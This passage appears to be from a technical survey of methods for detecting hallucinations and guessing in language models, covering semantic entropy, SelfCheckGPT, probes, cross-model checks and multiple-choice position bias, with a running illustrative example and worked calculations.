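Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, start from the same premise but score a statement instead of a question. Their method compares each sentence of a reply with 20 further samples, using only the text. They tried five measures of agreement. In one, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence, scoring 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else, and the scores are averaged over the samples. In another, an entailment classifier estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and these probabilities are averaged.

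SelfCheckGPT tested these measures on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, with all 1,908 sentences labelled by hand. The method identified inaccurate sentences considerably better than methods based on token probabilities. However, 73% of the sentences contained some inaccuracy, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would find occasional errors in a more reliable model's output.

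For the ten Wendlake replies, semantic entropy gives the question a single score of 1.280 nats, whichever answer the user saw. SelfCheckGPT, comparing a new reply with those ten, would give "Hereford" a score of 0.6, because six of the ten disagree with it, and "Ludlow", the correct answer, a worse score of 0.9. Scoring individual statements is more useful for a long text in which only some statements are well supported by the other samples.

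*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims by sorting 25 samples into those that entail the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The claim's score is the entropy of these three shares, so it is zero both when all 25 samples entail the claim and when all 25 contradict it. SelfCheckGPT avoids this problem because it measures disagreement with the claim, not just variation among the samples.

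### Accuracy and cost in later comparisons

Semantic entropy has done less well in some newer tests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied 16 detectors to the same replies from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows each detector's AUROC, averaged over eight question-answering datasets, as a range across the four models. Perplexity here measures how improbable the model's own reply was, token by token.

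| Detector | Replies per question | What it needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several | Samples, token probabilities, a way to judge entailment | 0.59–0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Several | Samples, an entailment classifier | 0.63–0.74 |
| Perplexity | One | Token probabilities | 0.67–0.76 |
| Semantic entropy probe | One | Internal activations, training | 0.65–0.81 |
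| SAPLMA, a classifier of true and false statements | One | Internal activations, labelled training data | 0.74–0.81 |

Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all four models with much less computation. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, because it used five samples per question where Farquhar and colleagues used ten. The datasets also differ, and include multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage. It is unclear how much each change contributed to the drop from 0.79. *BEACON* (2026) also reports a low AUROC for semantic entropy alone, at 0.595, and 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT. A detector that combined 31 measures, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825.

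The semantic entropy probe is a substitute that needs less computation. It is a small classifier trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations during a single reply. Only training requires repeated sampling, so scoring a new question takes one reply. In Li and colleagues' tests, the probe did clearly better than semantic entropy itself on three of the four models and about equally well on the fourth. The probe may have averaged out some of the noise in scores based on five samples, or picked up other signs of error.

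These tests trained and evaluated the probes on different questions from the same datasets. Farquhar and colleagues found that a trained classifier got worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, so the probes' advantage could shrink in ordinary use. Semantic entropy remains attractive when an experimenter has no labelled examples or does not know what users will ask, because it needs no training.

Generating the replies takes most of the computation in sampling methods. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough, and that grouping them took little computation because each new reply only has to be compared with one member of each existing group. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) lists perplexity as needing one pass through the model and P(True) as needing two, while semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT need one for every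 sample. The value of the extra passes depends on the task. Li and colleagues found that sampling methods were more competitive on reasoning and programming than on question answering.

Another option is to divide the same number of samples among several models. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, split about 40 samples per question among the models in a team and computed the entropy of the pooled answers. In 92% of 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, the pooled entropy had a higher AUROC than the entropy from the team's best model when it produced all the samples, although the average gain was only 1.8%. Models with different training are less likely to invent the same answer, so pooling can expose some errors that one model repeats. Pooling also often cost less, because some samples came from cheaper models.

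### Why abstentions have to come out first

Ten replies of "I don't know" score 0, just as ten correct answers do.

Entropy is also misleading when a model mixes answers with abstentions. Five replies of "Ludlow" and five of "I don't know" have an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as five of "Ludlow" and five of "Hereford", although only the second set contains conflicting answers. To tell them apart, an experimenter can report the abstention rate first and then compute entropy over the remaining replies. The first set then has an abstention rate of 50% and an entropy of 0, and the second has 0% and 0.69 nats. If only one or two answers remain, their entropy means very little.

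GPT-4 declined to answer some of the questions about its biographies, so Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". This makes sense for deciding whether to trust the original claim, since a model that cannot answer a question about the claim offers no support for it. But it gives a model that consistently abstains the same score as one that invents a different answer each time.

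A list of phrases can also miss abstentions such as "I don't know", which contains none of the four strings. Three such replies and the original claim would form groups of three and one, with an entropy of 0.56 nats, well below the maximum of 1.39 for four answers. Li and colleagues had a language model label each reply as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and left the abstentions out of the scoring. This method doesn't depend on exact wording, but its results describe only the questions that the tested model answered.

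### Unanswerable questions are a different target

Nguyen and colleagues used semantic entropy as a baseline in their study of the commit-abstain circuit. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 and tested how well the entropy separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The mean AUROC over three datasets ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 across the ten models and averaged about 0.53. Two models scored below 0.5, which means their entropy tended to be lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. On the same questions, the model's initial preference for answering over abstaining had a mean AUROC between 0.69 and 0.85, depending on the model.

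This is consistent with the 2024 results because the two tests measure different things. Farquhar and colleagues asked whether a model's answer was wrong, while Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the question had an answer, which does not depend on the model's reply. The table shows how the two tests can give different results.

| Question | Ten replies | Wrong answer? | Unanswerable? | Semantic entropy |
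|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendlake's birthplace | Ludlow every time | No | No | Low |
| Wendlake's birthplace | Various wrong towns | Yes | No | High |
| What Wendlake dreamed one night | "Nobody could know" every time | No | Yes | Low |
| What Wendlake dreamed one night | Various invented dreams | Yes | Yes | High |
| What Wendlake dreamed one night | One invented dream every time | Yes | Yes | Low |

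High entropy goes with a wrong answer in every row except the last, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Entropy is a poor guide to whether a question is answerable, because it is high when a model has not learned the birthplace, which is an answerable question, and low when a model correctly declines to describe the dream, which is not.

Correct abstentions can even push the AUROC below 0.5. Suppose a model abstains in all ten samples on 70% of the unanswerable questions, which gives them zero entropy, and on the other 30% invents answers so varied that their entropy is higher than on any answerable question. Suppose also that only half the answerable questions have zero entropy. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475. This is slightly worse than chance, even though every question on which the model invented an answer scored higher than all the others.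 Something like this may have happened in Nguyen and colleagues' test, since the settings they give for semantic entropy include no step for removing abstentions.

Some unanswerable questions also tend to produce the same wrong answer every time. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a passage states that many of the Labour Party's key figures were not returned to the Scottish Parliament. The question asks whose key figures were returned, which the passage does not say. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The passage makes this an obvious reply, so further samples would probably repeat it. The question comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions written to induce mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately used the earlier version, which lacks those questions, because they did not expect such questions to produce errors that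 vary from sample to sample.

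## What if the model gives the same wrong answer every time?

A model that wrongly names Hereford as Tobias Wendlake's birthplace in 19 of 20 replies has the same low entropy as one that names Ludlow, the correct answer, just as often. Entropy therefore can't distinguish the two models, and neither can any other score that depends only on the spread of answers. More samples don't help, because they only measure the same distribution more precisely.

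Consistent answers can still be more accurate on average. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered. Consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and inconsistent ones 34%. Discarding the inconsistent answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of the errors would remain. In 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

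Agreement between samples is a much weaker sign of a correct answer on questions that a model often gets wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer and 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 are all wrong and all mean the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

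The number of questions that get the same wrong answer every time depends on the sampling temperature. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and the only other answer has 0.1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.988. The chance that 15 samples all give that answer then rises from 21% to 83%.

Step-by-step reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The study measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If four wrong answers are Hereford and two are Leominster, 7 of the 15 possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.47. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. It also reduced the number of wrong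 answers, so it did not make majority voting less useful overall. The problems were in mathematics and academic subjects, and the effect could differ for a simple question about a birthplace.

### Where repeated errors come from

Some falsehoods are common in the training text. If several websites copied an auction catalogue's mistake about Wendlake, a model would learn "Hereford" as the answer just as it learns a fact, because pretraining rewards predicting the text whether or not it is true. Tan and colleagues suggest widespread misconceptions as a cause of self-consistent errors, but they did not test this.

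A model can also repeat an error when its training text is accurate. Texts about Barack Obama often mention Chicago, so a model may name it as his birthplace instead of Honolulu, an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Similarly, if Wendlake had his workshop in Hereford, a model could wrongly name Hereford as his birthplace.

In other cases, the model can recall the right answer but does not give it for a particular prompt. This can overlap with a misleading association, since a model that says Chicago under one prompt may say Honolulu under another.

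### Errors on facts the model can recall

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) classify errors by whether the model can recall the fact and how certain it is of its wrong answer. They tested three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Given three worked examples, each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference and as absent if none did, and set aside the few questions in between.

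They then asked the questions using other prompts, which had one worked example instead of three. Some prompts asked for accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Dataset | All six answers right | Some right | None right | Known facts missed under the other prompts |
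|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65–67% | 3–4% | 29–32% | 4–6% |
| Natural Questions | 31–35% | 5% | 60–64% | 7–14% |

On average, the models failed to answer about 30% of the questions in TriviaQA and 62% of those in Natural Questions correctly in any of six attempts. These figures probably overstate how many facts the models lacked, because a model that gives the right answer only occasionally can easily fail to give it in six attempts. The scoring also required an exact match, which can reject correct answers that are worded differently, but Simhi and colleagues checked 40 answers marked wrong and found only one that was essentially right.

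Even prompts that asked for accuracy caused errors. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The drop from three worked examples to one may explain some of these errors.

Simhi and colleagues checked the classification by steering the model. They took the average internal activity on correct answers, subtracted the average on wrong ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity as it answered. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on facts the model could recall and 5–7% of the errors on facts it had never given correctly. This supports the distinction, but most errors of both kinds remained, so steering can't be used to determine whether a model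 has a particular fact.

The three measures of certainty were the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most probable one, and semantic entropy. The threshold for each measure was the value that best separated equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on recallable facts counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. If a model gets 10% of recallable facts wrong and is certain in a quarter of those errors, it makes confident errors on 2.5% of recallable facts.

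Confident errors also recurred across different prompts more often than other errors, which suggests they are not random noise. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, had already found such errors using two prompts, one of them a child's request for help with a school project. In both studies, instruction-tuned models tended to be more certain than base models when they were wrong. The first-token probability was at least 0.5 for about 20% of Mistral 7B's errors, and at least 0.9 for about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors.

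The 9–43% range covers only facts the models could recall. It does not show how often a model that lacks a fact repeats one wrong answer, because six wrong answers could name the same town or six different ones.

Rewording the question can expose an error that depends on the prompt. It is less likely to expose a learned falsehood or a strong association, because these may persist however the question is worded. In Zhang and colleagues' paraphrase tests, about two-thirds of the consistent errors stayed the same in every version of the question.

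### Do internal states reveal the error?

A probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could detect a repeated hallucination if the model processed true and false answers differently.

Cheang and colleagues tested this with 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning it relied on something the model had learned about the person. They called the other errors unassociated. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors.

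The model produced associated hallucinations through the same steps as correct answers. Early layers built a representation of the person, middle layers carried it to the end of the prompt, and later layers turned it into an answer. Some of this similarity follows from the definition of associated hallucinations, which requires a strong dependence on the name. However, interventions on other parts of the process also affected both kinds of answer similarly.

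Associated hallucinations had low entropy, like correct answers, while unassociated hallucinations had much higher entropy. Associated hallucinations were also more common for famous people, making up 14% of answers about the people whose Wikipedia pages had the most views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest.

A probe on Llama's final activations separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated ones with an AUROC of only 0.69. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.84 and 0.62 for agreement among five samples, and 0.86 and 0.49 for the probability of the answer. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. But 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the activations contain some information about truth.

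Training a model to refuse had the same problem. A version of Llama trained to refuse on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new ones, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. A version trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new ones.

Tan and colleagues found a stronger signal when they grouped errors by whether the model repeated them. The table shows the AUROC for separating each group from correct answers, as a range across four models and two datasets.

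| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. Every such error has perfect agreement, while some correct answers vary. The probes, which did not have this limitation, lost accuracy on self-consistent errors but remained useful, especially on questions similar to their training data.

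*GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with gradients. The gradient it uses shows how a model's parameters would have to change to reduce the entropy of its prediction for the first token of its answer. For each layer, the method estimates how many dimensions the gradient effectively spans and divides this by the same estimate for the layer's activations. The paper interprets the ratio as the new knowledge a question requires relative to the knowledge it activates. A classifier then uses the ratios from all layers to predict whether the model can answer.

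On Llama 3.1 8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.888 on Natural Questions and 0.895 on TriviaQA. The best competing method scored 0.793 and 0.855.

These scores and Cheang and colleagues' conclusion can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues labelled a question as answerable if enough of the model's sampled answers were correct, and did not separate associated errors from unassociated ones. When a test combines two kinds of error, its AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. Cheang and colleagues' figures for Llama give 84% × 0.93 + 16% × 0.69 = 0.89. A detector could therefore match the gradient method's score and still be poor at detecting associated hallucinations.

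This calculation shows only that the results are compatible, because it uses the mix of errors from a different dataset and combines two separately trained probes. A direct test would measure the gradient method's AUROC for each kind of error.

Probes score 0.69 on associated hallucinations and 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent errors. These two groups of errors are not the same, because a model can repeat an answer that depends little on the subject's name. The gap also shrinks when the probe is used on an unfamiliar dataset. The results suggest that internal states give a weak to moderate signal of repeated errors, which is useful for choosing answers to check but not for certifying that an answer is true.

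### Does the wording give it away?

Most users cannot see a model's activations, but they can see whether it writes "I think" or "might". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version with the main referent removed. For example, in the second version, "this chief" replaced Geronimo's name in a question about which tribe he led. The researchers did not ask the models to state their confidence.

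The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. That share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. A hedge is a reason for caution, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but the lack of one is little reassurance because 40% of unhedged answers were also wrong.

Sadi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.56. For a signal that is either present or absent, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the hedging rates for wrong and correct answers, which here gives 0.568. Their figure differs slightly because they used three levels of certainty. A model that hedged a quarter of its wrong answers and none of its correct ones would still have an AUROC of only about 0.62.

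With the referent removed, the models had to guess what the question was about or ask for clarification. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to clear ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. The labels also involved some judgement, because the two raters agreed only moderately on hedging at first. They agreed fully after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results do not show whether models hedge less often when they repeat the same hallucination than when their hallucinations vary.

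### Checking against a second model

A second model may not have learned the same falsehood or association. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, then measured how improbable the answer's tokens were under the second model. This takes one forward pass and generates no new text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, this measure had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy.

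The advantage was less consistent on TriviaQA. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Llama 3 8B with a supporting passage in the prompt, the AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity. A checking model that lacks a fact can assign a low probability to the correct answer, so disagreement does not show which model is wrong.

Tan and colleagues noticed that different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. So they trained a probe on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer, and combined it with the original probe. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

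Other studies have found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after adjusting for whether they came from the same company.

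The 9.6% and 60% figures are percentages of different totals. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answer every time to each of 100 questions, and a second model gets 84 of them right and 16 wrong. If the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 10 of those 16, the overlap is 10% of the first model's errors but about 60% of the questions both got wrong. Multiple-choice tests also make matches more likely, because each question has few wrong options.

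Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models make many of the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives stable answers to 100 questions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a second model agrees with 70 of the right ones. If the second model also agrees with 2 of the wrong answers, 97% of the answers they share are correct, but if it agrees with 12 of them, only 85% are.

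Recent models share confident errors. Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both gave consistent wrong answers, about 3.5 times the number expected if the models failed independently. Some of the excess could come from hard questions that both models tend to miss. In a small comparison, Ding found that gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same option on 10 of them. The answer key may be wrong on some of these.

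Choosing a suitable second model could reduce the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares models on GPQA Diamond by pairing five samples from each and excluding pairings in which both are right. Two of the models gave the same wrong answer in 46.5% of the remaining pairings, while another two did so in only 2.1%. Even a well-chosen second model may repeat a falsehood that is common on the web, because both models probably learned from many of the same pages. If those pages all give Hereford, an experimenter needs a source independent of them, such as the parish register.

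## What does guessing look like when the model must choose an option?

Two models can both score 25% on a long test of four-option questions, and choose A, B, C and D equally often, even though only one of them guesses uniformly. The flat model gives every option on every question a probability of 0.25, which produces the maximum entropy of 1.386 nats. The confident model puts 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others, for an entropy of about 0.17 nats. Its top option varies from question to question independently of the right answer, so it is confidently wrong on three-quarters of the questions.

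Accuracy and letter counts cannot distinguish the flat model from the confident one because both are totals over the whole test. Both models give each letter an average probability of 0.25 across the questions, so the entropy of that average is 1.386 nats for both. An experimenter has to compute the entropy of each question first and then average the results, which gives 1.386 nats for the flat model and 0.17 for the confident one. If the probabilities are unavailable, the experimenter can ask each question twice at temperature 1. The confident model repeats its choice 94% of the time and the flat model 25%.

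### Why ignorance seldom looks uniform

A model that lacks a fact can still favor a letter, a place in the list, or an option that sounds like an answer. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos et al., 2026) measured letter preferences in 32 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Its benchmark has 3,132 questions about the regions of France, each with five options, including "I don't know". The paper counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. Its option bias index is the percentage of answers that would have to move to another letter for the model to choose each letter as often as that letter is correct.

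The index was largest for base models and for models that scored near chance. The table shows four of these and a stronger model for comparison. The accuracy and favourite letter are for prompts without solved examples.

| Model | Accuracy | Favourite letter | Option bias, no examples | Option bias, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire-7B (base) | 22.1% | D, 56% | 50.9 | 34.5 |
| CroissantLLM Chat | 20.8% | C, 48% | 35.5 | 38.7 |
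| Gemma 4 E2B (base) | 44.1% | A, 59% | 38.3 | 10.3 |
| Claire-Mistral-7B (base) | 48.0% | A, 55% | 34.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.5% | B, 22% | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Solved examples removed most of the bias of the two base models that scored well above chance. Perhaps the examples taught them the format, so they could use some knowledge instead of defaulting to a letter. The chance-level models stayed biased, though the letter they chose most often changed, from D to C for Claire-7B. One exception to the pattern was Luciole-1B, an instruction-tuned model that scored 42.4% but still had a bias of 43.3 points.

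The index does not measure how evenly a model spreads its probability on a single question, because it uses only the most probable letter. A model that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 on every question has a normalised entropy of 0.9997, yet it answers A every time. Claire-7B could therefore be close to uniform guessing or far from it.

In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter Llama models prompts with no correct answer. Both models always chose E when asked for a random letter from A to J with no question, and always chose I when given only the answer format. Such repetition is unsurprising under greedy decoding, but the letter chosen evidently depends on the prompt's wording. A nonsense question with real options produced nearly even letter counts, so the options must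 have influenced the choice. A model can therefore produce even letter counts without ever guessing at random.

A model can also favor an option because of its content. *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2022) tested RoBERTa, a model from 2019, by deleting the question, swapping in an unrelated one, or replacing the right answer with an option from another question. A model without preferences would then choose at random, but RoBERTa significantly preferred some options to others. Such preferences can raise a model's score. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models got a considerable number of questions right after seeing only the options.

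### Letter or position?

In most tests the first option is labelled A, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They first moved the right answer to the same letter on every MMLU question. A Llama model with 30 billion parameters scored 53.1% on the original test, 68.2% when every right answer was A, and 41.2% when every right answer was D.

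They then shuffled the letters, so that D might label the first option, and in another version removed the letters and had the model give the text of its choice. To measure bias, they computed accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points in the usual format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so the model's preference was mainly for letters rather than positions. Several of the other 19 models kept a marked preference for certain positions. Models also differ in which option they favour. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found that some models avoided D, although their design could not show whether the models were avoiding the letter or its position.

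Newer and larger models are less sensitive to the position of the right answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. For Qwen3 1.7B, the gap was 15.3 points, and it grew to 56.9 when the prompt included five solved examples. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 3.6 points without the examples and 2.2 with them. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen3 1.7B's gap to 5.1 points. In Chinese, however, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with that prompt.

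Some of this improvement may come from knowing more answers rather than guessing more evenly. A model that knows an answer will pick it in any position, so a preference for one position mostly shows on the questions it doesn't know. If a model knows 90% of the answers and picks A on all the others, the gap is only 10 points. A small gap on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the model guesses evenly.

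### Removing the preference

Cyclic permutation puts each option under each letter once. If the options are Ludlow, Hereford, Shrewsbury and Leominster, the experimenter asks the model four times where Tobias Wendlake was born, moving the top town to the bottom of the list between questions. Averaging each town's probability over the four orders cancels a fixed preference for a letter or position.

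However, the averaging can hide a model's preference for one letter. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.97 averages 0.25 for every town, as if it had guessed evenly. The table shows how normalised entropy, computed in three ways, distinguishes such a model from the others.

| Behaviour | Within each order | Averaged by town | Averaged by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every option 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
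| Gives A 0.97 in every order | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Gives Hereford 0.97 in every order | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |

Only the model in the top row guesses uniformly. The model in the bottom row follows the content and has a stable false belief.

Running every question four times quadruples the compute, so Zheng and colleagues estimate the letter preference on about 5% of the questions and remove it from the rest. Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior preference for that letter multiplied by the probability the model would give the option without that preference. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Over a full rotation, every option appears once under every letter, so the options add the same amount to each letter's average log-probability, and any differences between the averages must come from the letters. On the remaining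 questions, the method subtracts the log of the prior from each letter's log-probability. With four options, this takes an average of 1.15 runs per question instead of 4.

Suppose a model's priors for A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and its beliefs are 0.4 for Ludlow and 0.2 for each of the other towns. If Ludlow is at D, the letters get probabilities of 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.18, and the model answers A. Dividing each probability by the letter's prior and rescaling gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which are the model's original beliefs about the towns. The correction works only if the prior is stable. Adding solved examples to the prompt changed which letter had the highest prior in Claire-7B, so an experimenter should estimate the prior again for each prompt format.

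*SCOPE* (2025) measures the prior with a null prompt, which contains no real question, and then puts the right answer most often under the letters the model picks least. This keeps a model from scoring well just by picking its most frequent letter, but it overcorrects in a test for absent knowledge. A model that followed only the priors above would score 19%. If the right answer appeared equally often under each letter, that model would score exactly 25%, whatever its priors. It is also unclear which null prompt to use, since the most frequent letter differed between Cacioli's null prompts.

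Another approach is to change the options and check whether the answer changes. *Second Guess* (2026) adds "I don't know" at a random position among four options and treats any change of answer as a sign of guessing. The added option moves each option after it down a letter. A model that always chooses D would therefore pick different content in four of the five possible placements, while a model that always chooses A would do so in only one.

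Cavalin and colleagues ask each five-option question in 26 versions, some with the options reordered, some with most of the wrong options removed, and some with "none of the above" added. They use the share of questions a model gets right in every version as a proxy for real knowledge. For GPT-4o on medical questions, that share was at least 10 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy. The method excludes answers that change between versions, but it still counts a stable opinion that happens to be right as knowledge. If the confident model's opinions followed the content of the options, it would get about a quarter of the questions right in every version under greedy decoding.

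Much of this work uses the probability of the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that the order of the options may not affect an instruction-tuned model's first-token probabilities and its written answer equally. So a correction based on the first token may not suit a test that scores the written answer.

### What a score near chance can rule out

A model that guesses on 120 four-option questions should get about 30 right. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 120), or 4 percentage points, so a score of 25% has a 95% interval of about 17% to 33%.

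The correction for guessing converts an accuracy into an estimate of how much a model knows. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among m options on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives:

k = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

An accuracy of 40% on four-option questions gives k = 0.2, so half of the right answers were lucky guesses. A model that knows 10% of the facts has an expected score of 32.5%, which is inside the interval above, so a chance-level score on 120 questions cannot rule out that much knowledge.

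The binomial test can also miss a small amount of knowledge. It gives the probability of scoring at least as high as the model did if every answer is a guess. On 120 four-option questions, a model needs 39 right answers to show at the 5% level that it does better than chance. A model that knew 12 answers and guessed the other 108 would average 39, so it would score below 39 nearly half the time.

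Lowering the upper limit on k to 5% takes about 510 four-option questions, and lowering it to 1% takes about 12,800. More options make the test more sensitive. With ten options, a chance-level score on 120 questions puts the upper limit on k at about 6%. These figures assume that the questions are independent, which several questions about the same clockmaker would not be.

The correction also works one question at a time, which helps when the number of options varies. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, gives 1 point for a right answer and −1/(K − 1) for a wrong one, where K is the number of options, so uniform guessing averages zero. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies the same penalty to 31 models but lets them abstain for a score of zero. The resulting ranking stayed close to the ranking by plain accuracy.

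The formula misestimates k, the share of answers the model knows, when the model neither knows an answer nor guesses evenly among all four options. A model that can rule out two options on every question scores 50%, which gives k = 0.33 even if it knows none of the answers outright. A model that knows 20% of the answers and has firm false beliefs about the rest scores 20%, which gives k = −0.07. If D is correct on 30% of the questions, a model that always chooses D gets k = 0.07 without knowing anything.

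A chi-square test on the letter counts can detect a model's habit of favoring certain letters. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on 50 questions. An even split would be 12.5 each. Squaring the four differences, dividing each by 12.5 and adding the results gives 10.5. If the system chose letters uniformly at random, it would produce a value at least that large about 1.5% of the time.

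However, the system answered 84% of these questions correctly. At most 8 of its 22 choices of D were wrong, so D was the right answer at least 14 times, and the answer key may explain part of the excess of Ds. The key would be a better baseline for the counts than an even split. The developers then asked each question with its options in three different orders and took a majority vote. Accuracy on a separate set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed.

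### Why a score below chance implies knowledge

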